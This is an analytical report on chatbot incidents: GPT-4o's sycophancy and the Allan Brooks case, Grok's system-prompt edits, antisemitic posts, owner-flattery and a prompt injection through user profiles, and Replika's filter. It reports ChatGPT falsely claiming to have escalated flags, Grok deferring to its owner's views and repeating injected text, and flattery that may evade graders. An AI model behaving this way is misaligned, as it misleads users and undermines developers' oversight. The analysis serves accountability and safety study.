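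Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT show how this could affect one person. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that the world's fate was in his hands, that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

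The flattering update had been gone since April 29, and the only change to GPT-4o that OpenAI listed in May was an instruction about generating images. If Brooks used the default model, he was talking to the restored version. His case would then be evidence that the rollback left a serious form of the fault in place, at least in very long conversations, though one user's transcripts can't show how common it was.

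Brooks also tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. When Brooks wrote to the company's support team, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Handling reports this way makes it hard for a developer to tell whether a fault has come back, because some of the users best placed to report it are telling the chatbot instead or getting form letters.

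Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths or mental health crises. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, allege that GPT-4o encouraged him. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Raine died two weeks before the April 25 update, so the family's allegations concern an earlier version of the model, like the one the rollback restored.

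### Routing and retraining

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Weights in service |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | New |
| By August 13, 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Older, for those who select it |
| Before October 3, 2025 | Sensitive messages go to reasoning models | Depend on the message |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 Instant, the default model | New |
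| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | No GPT-4o in the app |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models. This addresses the cause more directly than a line in the system prompt, but a model penalized for flattery may learn to flatter in ways the grader doesn't recognize, and its test scores would still look good. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had made a related point in April 2025. He wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that more skillful flattery would be harder to detect.

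Later in August, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. This fits Brooks's experience, since agreement can reinforce itself over a long conversation, as Bing's hostility probably did. OpenAI didn't cap conversation length as Microsoft had, but changed which model answered the difficult parts.

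OpenAI did this with a router, software that analyzes a conversation and chooses which model responds. When the router detected signs of acute distress, it sent that part of the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Routing is a surface fix, but unlike a filter, it gives the user a different answer instead of an error message. It works only if the router detects the problem, which is fairly easy when a user sounds frightened but harder when someone in Brooks's position, who may feel better than ever, writes with excitement.

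On October 3, OpenAI released a retrained GPT-5 Instant. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, and answers that fell short of the desired behavior declined by 65% to 80%. If 10% of answers had fallen short before, for example, 2% to 3.5% would afterwards. OpenAI compared the new version with the one from August 15 and used other language models to grade its baseline safety evaluations. The comparison does not directly measure GPT-4o's behavior, and the training addressed distress and delusion, which overlap with flattery but are not the same.

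OpenAI judged that the retrained GPT-5 Instant handled sensitive conversations as well as its reasoning model did, and began routing them to GPT-5 Instant instead. The change also covered people who had selected an older model without reasoning, so a GPT-4o user who wrote in distress could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant. This let OpenAI protect GPT-4o users without retraining GPT-4o.

### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

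By then OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it. The removal came without warning on August 7, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, observed that the loss of GPT-4o became the biggest complaint in the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, records people's complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o. Users of the companion app Replika had grieved similarly over an update in 2023.

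Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. On August 13, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the model was available to all of them by default and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

These users may not have wanted flattery. Jang had said in April that some people found GPT-4o's outgoing, emoji-heavy manner useful for brainstorming and design, while others found it embarrassing. Still, users have trouble telling warmth from agreement, and a reward signal based on their reactions doesn't separate the two well. Some people who are used to responses that agree with them will find a more critical successor cold.

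Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give users at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The case for this is good when the old model is only worse at coding, but weaker when the old model's manner is the suspected harm. The people most attached to the model may also be the ones it harms most, and a long transition keeps them talking to it. OpenAI compromised by offering GPT-4o only to paying users and letting its router switch them to another model when they seemed to be in distress.

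In October Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that would let users choose behavior closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days was short notice given what Altman had promised. Later that year, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, both less popular models. It did not change its API when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so other companies' programs could keep using the model for the time being.

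OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after GPT-4o. In January 2026 it changed the prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational, and in February it updated the model to make its tone more measured. On March 3 it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant and wrote that the model's tone and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. On March 16 it released another update to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI gave no cause for the teasers in its release notes. The model may have learned to keep people reading, or it may have picked up such phrases from its training text, a good deal of which is written that way.

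### Sycophancy in 2026

Users still complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT would flatter anyone. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tried five ways of provoking the flattery and came away with a different impression. The users and the reporter could easily both be right. If ChatGPT flatters in one conversation in ten, five independent attempts will miss it 59% of the time. A reporter's test conversations also lack the months of stored memories that a regular user may have built up.

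*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a much larger test of ChatGPT-5.3 and models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model the same 1,000 prompts through its app and through its API. Many came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the forum had blamed the poster, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o judged whether each answer offered emotional validation, avoided direct advice or accepted the poster's framing of the dispute. A model that is bad at criticizing its own user can still recognize flattery in another model's answers.

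In another part of the test, the researchers presented the same quarrel from each side in turn. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is asking, and a program can count how often this happens without a judge. OpenAI could have run a similar test on GPT-4o before April 2025, and the A/B results would not have affected the score.

In the study, the amount of sycophancy differed between the app and the API. This makes it harder to tell whether a developer has fixed the problem, since most outside tests use an API.

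Sycophancy also varies by topic. According to figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found it in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer that measured only the overall rate would miss the much higher rate for spirituality, the topic in which users are perhaps most likely to ask whether they are gods. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, because the companies counted different things in different conversations.

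## xAI's repeated edits to Grok's system prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to people who tag it in posts on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, has promised that Grok will be "maximally truth-seeking". Between February 2025 and August 2026, Grok's posts caused a series of scandals. xAI has usually blamed Grok's misbehavior on something outside the model, such as an employee acting alone, old code or users trying to trick it, whereas OpenAI put most of the blame for GPT-4o's flattery on how it had trained the model. xAI usually responded to offensive text, though not to sexualized images, by editing the system prompt.

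### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the line because xAI let Grok reveal its prompt to anyone who asked. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

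There is good evidence that this line was the cause, since it names exactly the sources that Grok was leaving out. When Fortune put the same questions to Grok for Nolan's article, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", so the old behavior seems to have come back once the line was gone. The line explains Grok's answers, but not why one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone. Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should" because users had caught the line, but users can only catch a bad instruction after it has started to affect answers.

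On May 14, Grok began bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and it continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* describes an exchange in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers and the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. Another reply was in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

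xAI had not yet explained anything, so 404 Media asked two researchers to guess at the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected the system prompt. Retraining would normally change the answers to relevant questions, he argued, and it would have taken much longer. A bad line in the system prompt, by contrast, can affect even a question about baseball. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt but mentioned two other possibilities. xAI could have fine-tuned Grok too heavily on a few examples. It could also have amplified the topic inside the network, as Anthropic once did deliberately to make a version of Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

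xAI confirmed the prompt theory. Its statement, reported by Neowin, described an unauthorized modification that told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that an employee had got around the company's code review, and that xAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor how the model had been changed. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the narrative of white genocide as real. A chatbot can invent such an instruction, and the baseball reply fits it only partly. Grok called the claims "debated" and noted that official data showed the farm killings as part of broader crime. If it recited the instruction correctly, the prompt controlled what Grok talked about more than what it concluded.

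By the next day Grok appeared normal and refused to discuss white genocide or other conspiracy theories. Deleting one line would not obviously cause these refusals, so xAI may have also added an instruction or a filter. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI also blamed the unauthorized change for something quite different. When asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok expressed skepticism about the accepted figure of 6 million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Guzdial's argument doesn't point to the prompt here, because the answer was on topic. An instruction about South Africa has no obvious connection to the Holocaust, though a broader instruction to distrust official accounts might. Without the wording, outsiders had no way to check.

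### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, xAI then added two lines to the published prompt, one instructing Grok not to shrink from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated" and the other instructing it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

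On Tuesday, July 8, a user posted a screenshot of a woman in a TikTok video, and another asked Grok who she was. Grok tagged the account of someone named Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. It added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", and when users asked what this meant, it replied that the name was Jewish. The accusation was baseless, since NPR found that what seemed to be the same video had been online as early as 2021. In another thread, a user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok named Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

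xAI changed a great deal in a few days. It deleted posts, stopped Grok's text replies and removed the published line about political incorrectness. It also said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter, but The Decoder noted that it gave no details. On July 12 it apologized and blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update had reactivated old instructions, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI held responsible. The first began "You tell it like it is" and said that Grok wasn't afraid of offending the politically correct. The second told it to reflect "the tone, context and language of the post" in its reply. The third told it to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information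 already in the post.

xAI said it had found the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and see what changes. The company then removed the old code, restructured the surrounding system and, according to Gizmodo's *The Day Grok Tried to Be Human*, ran simulations to check whether the behavior would recur.

xAI's explanation fits the timing somewhat better than the one in many news reports, which had blamed the published line about political incorrectness. xAI added that line on Sunday, but the posts peaked on Tuesday, after the Monday-night update. The line's removal on Tuesday seemed to support the news reports. However, The Decoder found that the prompt xAI wrote after the incident still allowed politically incorrect statements if they rested on empirical evidence, and no comparable wave of posts followed. This is weak evidence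 against the reports, because by then xAI had added its ban on hate speech and launched a new model, Grok 4. The published line could also have made the effect of the old lines worse.

The July update also got past the safeguards that xAI had promised in May. xAI described it as a change to an "upstream code path", and a review of edits to the prompt file might not cover code that inserts text from elsewhere. The monitoring was slow too. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the update, which went live at 11 p.m. the night before, stayed active for 16 hours, until 3 p.m.

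### How matching the tone of a thread can produce extremist posts

An instruction to match the tone of a post can lead Grok to match the tone of hate speech, because anyone on X can tag Grok in a thread that already contains hate speech, and the software puts that thread into the context. A tester who tried the instruction only in threads about baseball would see friendly baseball talk and approve it.

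A simple model shows why the instruction matters so much there. Suppose that Grok writes each reply in one of two voices, a neutral one or an extremist one, and call the probability of the extremist voice $q$. Let $n$ be the number of extremist posts already in the thread, and $k$ the factor by which each of them multiplies the odds of the extremist voice:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{99}\,k^{n}$$

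With no extremist posts in the thread, $q$ is 1% whatever $k$ is. Suppose that a model with ordinary instructions has $k = 1.2$. Three extremist posts then raise $q$ only to 1.7%. If the instruction to reflect the tone raises $k$ to 5, one extremist post gives 4.8%, two give 20% and three give 56%. (The numbers are invented, and real replies have more than two voices.)

Grok's own replies count toward $n$, so one bad reply makes the next more likely, as it probably did for Bing. xAI described the same effect when it wrote that the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. CBS News observed that Grok several times admitted its mistake about Steinberg and then made more antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. By then the context contained many of its earlier posts on the subject.

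The instructions to be engaging and not to repeat the post probably had a similar effect. A neutral reply to an inflammatory post often only restates what is known. If Grok has to add something new in the style of the thread, the easiest addition is a more extreme version of what is already there.

### Whether the prompt or the model was the cause

On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston disputed this and, according to KnowTechie, cited examples in which Grok had started the hateful content without provocation.

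The Steinberg exchange supports Johnston. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* shows that the user asked only "Who is this lady?" The screenshot contained a crude remark about women in the military, and matching its tone might explain some of Grok's hostility, but not why the hostility was aimed at Jews. Grok must have got "every damn time" from its training or from other X posts it retrieved.

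Johnston's examples are therefore strong evidence against Musk's explanation. They are weaker evidence against xAI's, because an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offense applies to every question, including innocent ones. xAI acknowledged that the lines had led Grok to offer unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. It remains unclear why Grok produced this particular content when told to be provocative.

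xAI's apology maintained that the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers Grok". The same day, Musk gave a rather different impression. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces. The foundation model is the model before post-training, and Musk expected the next one to be much better because xAI was being more selective about its data.

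The two statements can both be true, since xAI was describing the update, which changed the instructions but not the weights, and Musk was explaining why no instruction worked well. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both MechaHitler and the opposite extreme, which he described with a string of insults for the left. On this view, the July 7 update triggered a tendency already in the weights. However, Musk may have been complaining about Grok's politics in general, and a few hours of attempts by one person don't show that a better prompt was impossible.

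Two academics also suspected the model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the posts probably came from an early, unannounced release of Grok 4. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Ringer as saying that a real fix would probably require retraining, and that new filters and prompt changes would be "Band-Aids". xAI's later apology, if accurate, rules out Ringer's guess about Grok 4.

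Two comparisons would separate the explanations. xAI, or anyone with the same access, could take a few hundred real threads from July 8, including whatever posts the software had retrieved, and run them through Grok with and without the three lines. It could then give the same threads and the same lines to a different company's model. Counting the hateful replies would give one of these patterns:

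| Grok with the lines | Grok without them | Other model with the lines | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Many | The lines would corrupt most models |
| Many | Few | Few | The lines set off something particular to Grok |
| Many | Many | Few | Grok's weights, or text the software retrieved |

xAI's ablations amount to the first comparison. Its statement that it had identified the responsible lines implies few hateful replies without them, which counts against the bottom row. It published no rates, however, and didn't report how many threads it had tried.

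In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a line very similar to the first of xAI's had little effect on the original GPT-4.1, which partly answers the question for the other model. This result amounts to a "few" in the third column of the table. It makes the middle row the most likely, though not by a wide margin, because the experiment used ordinary questions instead of hostile threads and lacked the instruction to reflect the tone of the post.

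If the middle row is right, the root cause was Grok's training. The update was the latest change before the posts appeared, but if another model would have behaved well with the same lines, the posts would not have occurred without Grok's earlier training. Removing the lines was still the right thing to do that afternoon, but a later instruction or thread could still bring out the same tendency.

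### Grok 4 and its searches for itself

xAI found two more faults within a week of launching Grok 4. The first appeared when users asked the model for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the internet, found the MechaHitler posts, which had become a meme, and sometimes gave that as the answer. The second appeared when users asked "What do you think?" According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, and it then searched for what the company or Musk had written on the subject so as to agree with them.

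Both faults involve retrieval. Bing had become hostile after finding tweets and articles about Sydney, and Grok was now retrieving web pages about itself. Deleting the July 7 instructions could not prevent this, because the behavior they had caused was widely documented online.

xAI's remedy was again a prompt edit. Willison (2025) found the new lines on GitHub. One requires Grok's answers to come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another tells it that for questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, outside sources "cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". The addition suggests that users had simply asked Grok to search anyway and that it had complied.

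The edit telling Grok to rely on its own knowledge about its identity is a reasonable patch when that knowledge is better than its search results, as it was for Grok 4, whose training data predated the MechaHitler meme. Later models' training data may include the meme. If so, the edit protects them less, and xAI would have to address the meme in the training data or in post-training.

Grok's searches for Musk's views are harder to explain. According to xAI, the model inferred that it should agree with its owner. That tendency must come from training, or from training combined with the prompt's statement of who built Grok. The new line in the prompt forbids one result of the tendency but does not remove the tendency itself. Four months later, Grok again seemed to give Musk special treatment.

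### Praise of Musk in November 2025

In February 2025, Grok criticized Musk and answered that both he and Trump deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". In November, it praised Musk excessively instead. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok said, among other things, that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* adds that Grok said he was funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ.

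Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. The term means wording a request to trick a model into giving an answer its developer didn't want. Some users were certainly looking for funny answers and asked insincere questions, such as one about resurrection. But The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to. Johnston had made the same objection in July.

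xAI's response also fits Musk's explanation badly. Grok's replies disappeared from X, and Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that xAI edited the published prompt to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. If clever users had been the whole problem, restricting which posts Grok could draw on would hardly have helped. The edit suggests that xAI suspected retrieval, much as it had in July, when it told Grok not to take its views from Musk. The July line covered opinions and may not have covered comparisons between Musk and an athlete.

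Anyone on X could easily have tested Musk's explanation before the prompt changed by asking Grok the same questions about another rich businessman who is about as fit. If Grok also ranks the other man above LeBron James, the wording of the questions caused the answers. If it does so only for Musk, something in the weights, the prompt or the retrieved posts favors him.

### Text from user profiles in August 2026

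On August 11, 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and posted a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) attributes the posts to users who had manipulated Grok into repeating text from their own profiles. "Manipulated" is accurate in this case because the users wrote the claims and Grok reproduced them, much as Tay had repeated dictated text ten years earlier.

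The "prompt-injection glitch" in the headlines was Grok's own explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), not a finding by xAI's engineers. Grok has a poor record of explaining its own behavior. In July 2025 it first called the name MechaHitler "pure satire", and in the following days, The Intercept (2025) reported, it denied that the incident had happened. The August 2026 explanation is probably right anyway, because the claims matched publicly visible text in the profiles.

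A prompt edit is a weak remedy for this kind of fault. The developer can tell the model to treat profile text as information and never obey or recite it, but models do not always follow such rules. An output filter would work better against the worst of these posts. A classifier can easily recognize a call to assassinate a named person, and even a crude word list would catch the plainest versions. The ban on hate speech that xAI announced in July 2025 either did not cover threats against individuals, failed to catch this one, or was no longer in use. A false accusation of a crime is harder to filter because the same words can appear in an accurate news report about someone else.

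### Published prompts as a safeguard

Babuschkin defended open prompts in February 2025 on the ground that users should be able to see what xAI was asking Grok to do. In a post he later deleted, he wrote that the company did not protect its system prompts for this reason. In the incidents where text written by somebody was the known or suspected cause, outsiders could sometimes read that text and sometimes not:

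| Text | Could outsiders read it at the time? |
|---|---|
| Line about Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Yes, by asking Grok |
| Unauthorized change, May 2025 | Only in Grok's unreliable retelling |
| "Politically incorrect" line, July 2025 | Yes, on GitHub |
| Reactivated instructions, July 2025 | Not in the published prompts |
| User profiles, August 2026 | Yes, but they were not part of the system prompt |

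The February incident is the best argument for openness about system prompts. The line in Grok's prompt plainly favored two powerful men, users found it quickly, and xAI was embarrassed into removing it. Openness also helped in November, when the published edit gave people a reason to doubt Musk's account of the cause.

Reading a prompt works less well when the instruction looks reasonable. The phrase "as long as they are well substantiated" could appear in a guide for journalists. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's instructions, its training and the material it draws on had all probably played a role, but a reader of the prompt sees only the instructions. Learning what a line does requires running the model with and without it.

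The published history lacked at least one of the July 7 instructions, which is a more basic gap. Willison urged xAI to update the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help with forgotten uploads, but it might not have caught these instructions. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates, and other code assembles the text that the model reads. If old code inserts extra lines during assembly, the real prompt will differ from even an accurate, up-to-date template. xAI could close this gap by publishing the assembled text, with users' own words and data removed.

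A user of Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, also raised concerns about secrecy that month by reporting that the model would not show its system prompt. Willison later added that this might be a display bug rather than a deliberate decision.

xAI did keep publishing for some time. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the contents of its GitHub collection, which included the prompts for Grok 4, for Grok 3 and for the bot on X. It also included text that xAI inserts ahead of requests made through its API. (An outsider who tries to test Grok "without a prompt" through the API is therefore still testing it with some of xAI's instructions.) Among the eight companies in the comparison, only Anthropic also published prompts for its leading models, so on this measure xAI was ahead of most of its rivals.

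The collection of Grok's system prompts was still public at the end of May 2026, but its files may not have matched what Grok was using by then, since a public page can stay up long after updates stop. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F overall and a D for information sharing, a grade based on ten indicators. Users could check the collection by asking Grok for its prompt and comparing the answer with the published file, if they repeated the request often enough to rule out invented text.

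## Filters on sexual content: Replika in 2023 and Grok in 2026

When Grok began producing sexualized images of real people in late December 2025, xAI limited who could use the feature and then blocked certain edits. The companion app Replika had relied on a filter for sexual content three years earlier. Sexual content is hard to filter because a message that one user enjoys may distress another, and whether a picture is abusive may depend on whether the person in it agreed.

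### Unwanted advances and the Italian order

The company Luka launched Replika in 2017 as a companion chatbot. The free version offered friendship, and a subscription of about $70 a year added romance and sexual roleplay. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) found dozens of one-star reviews complaining of unwanted sexual advances, including one from a reviewer who claimed to be a minor. One user, L.C. Kent, told the chatbot that its messages were unwelcome, but this seemed to make them worse. The reporter also got aggressive flirting from the free version with the relationship set to "friend", so the paywall wasn't keeping sexual content from users who hadn't asked for it.

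Luka did not publish a cause, but it later told the Italian regulator that it fine-tuned its model on snippets of conversations and users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "offensive". If people who enjoyed the flirting rated it highly and people who hated it deleted the app, as Kent did, this training could have taught the model to flirt with everyone. OpenAI's thumbs-up data may have similarly pushed GPT-4o toward flattery.

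Luka may also have wanted a more flirtatious product. It was advertising sexual features at the time. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), Luka's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, said the company put more emphasis on sexual content after seeing that it increased subscriptions. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex.

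On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block users who said they were underage.

### The filter and its partial reversal

Within days, Replikas around the world began refusing sexual roleplay with lines such as "let's change the subject". Vice reported that Kuyda had announced "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit without saying what they were. The blogger giovanh (2023) described a layer between the user and the model that replaced the model's answers with scripted text. This is an outsider's description, but it fits what users saw. Vice's own Replika mostly deflected requests for sex one day and suggested making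 out the next, so Luka was probably still adjusting the filter.

Kuyda told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order. The timing makes this hard to believe. In her favor, Luka had shut off the whole service in Italy, so the filter affected only people outside the regulator's reach. But Luka may have feared similar orders elsewhere. Either way, the filter was poorly suited to the regulator's main complaint, that Luka didn't know how old its users were, because it took sexual roleplay away from paying adults as well.

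Travis Butterworth, who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife, told Reuters that she had become "a shell of her former self". Other users said their chatbots no longer seemed to remember them. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

On March 24, Kuyda announced that only users who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that Butterworth did so and found that Lily Rose was immediately sexual again. Luka had evidently kept the old version working. Its public statements don't make clear whether the February update had only added a filter, which the company was now removing for some accounts, or had also replaced the model's weights, which would make the March change a rollback.

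The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. That figure may understate demand, because many eligible users had never paid for romantic features, and some had presumably stopped using the app or had not heard the news. Replika had about two million users, so if most were eligible, even 1% would be close to 20,000 people.

A week later Luka wrote to the Italian regulator that it had restricted sexual conversations to people who were active users on February 1. It had described the same policy to its customers as a restoration, and both descriptions were accurate. The cutoff date identified reasonably well who had lost a relationship they were used to. But it was a weak safeguard for minors, because the older accounts dated from the period when, according to the regulator, nobody had checked ages.

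The regulator, Garante privacy, suspended its order in June 2023 on condition that Luka add age checks and other protections. Its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found the new age checks still inadequate. Luka had added a way to flag conversations as inappropriate, but the regulator could not detect any effect from flagging. In May 2025 it announced a fine of 5 million euros and a new investigation into how Luka had trained the model. The regulator's findings concern data protection and age checks, and they don't explain why Replika made the advances.

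### How a threshold trades one error for another

giovanh wrote that the filter also blocked plenty of non-sexual conversation, and that no automated filter could avoid this. He was largely right. Unlike a list of banned words, a classifier gives each message $y$ a score $h(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The filter blocks the message if $h(y) \ge t$, where $t$ is a threshold the developer picks.

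An affectionate message and the opening of a sexual one can get the same score, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Luka has not published its scores or error rates, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose users exchange a million messages, of which 10,000 break the rule:

| Threshold | Rule-breaking messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,000 (30%) | 990 (0.1%) |
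| 0.5 | 1,000 (10%) | 9,900 (1%) |
| 0.2 | 200 (2%) | 49,500 (5%) |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter correctly allows 99% of harmless messages, but more than half of the messages it blocks are harmless because harmless messages are much more common than rule-breaking ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks about 4.5 more harmless messages for each additional rule-breaking message caught, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks about 50 more for each.

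Whether 50 is too many depends on how much harm each error does. A Replika user whose harmless message sets off the filter is rebuffed by something they think of as a partner. Someone refused a harmless beach scene by an image generator loses very little, while one harmful request that the filter misses may produce a sexual image of a real child. An image generator should therefore block requests at a much lower threshold than a companion app that serves only adults.

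Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved Replika's problem, though, because the score describes the message, while the regulator was concerned about who was reading it. Kent suggested letting people opt in to sexual content. Combined with a reliable age check, an opt-in would have protected minors and people who found the advances distressing, without changing Butterworth's conversations.

Luka told the regulator in May 2023 that, besides using a filter, it had trained its models to keep inappropriate content from emerging or escalating. It described the training only in general terms, and the model that older accounts could return to would still have sexual conversations.

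### Grief when a companion changes

In the 2024 working paper *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas (Harvard Business School), Castelo and colleagues used the Replika update to study how such changes affect users. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts per day rose from 93 before the update to 374 afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

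Forum posts can become more negative for other reasons, so the researchers compared the change with the same weeks of 2022 and with a different Replika update from June 2023. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the filter and fell slightly in both comparisons. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 65 of them, users explicitly expressed sadness, and in 40 they attributed it to having lost their Replika altogether.

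In the next experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. On a 100-point scale of mourning, people averaged 8 with no change and 51 with the cold companion. If the company also offered a return to the old version, the average for the cold companion fell to 39. So Luka's reversal probably helped, but the offer removed only about a quarter of the expected grief. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. These were predictions about an imaginary update, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

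De Freitas later published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covering 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers compared the 30 days before and after Replika's filter with the 30 days before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

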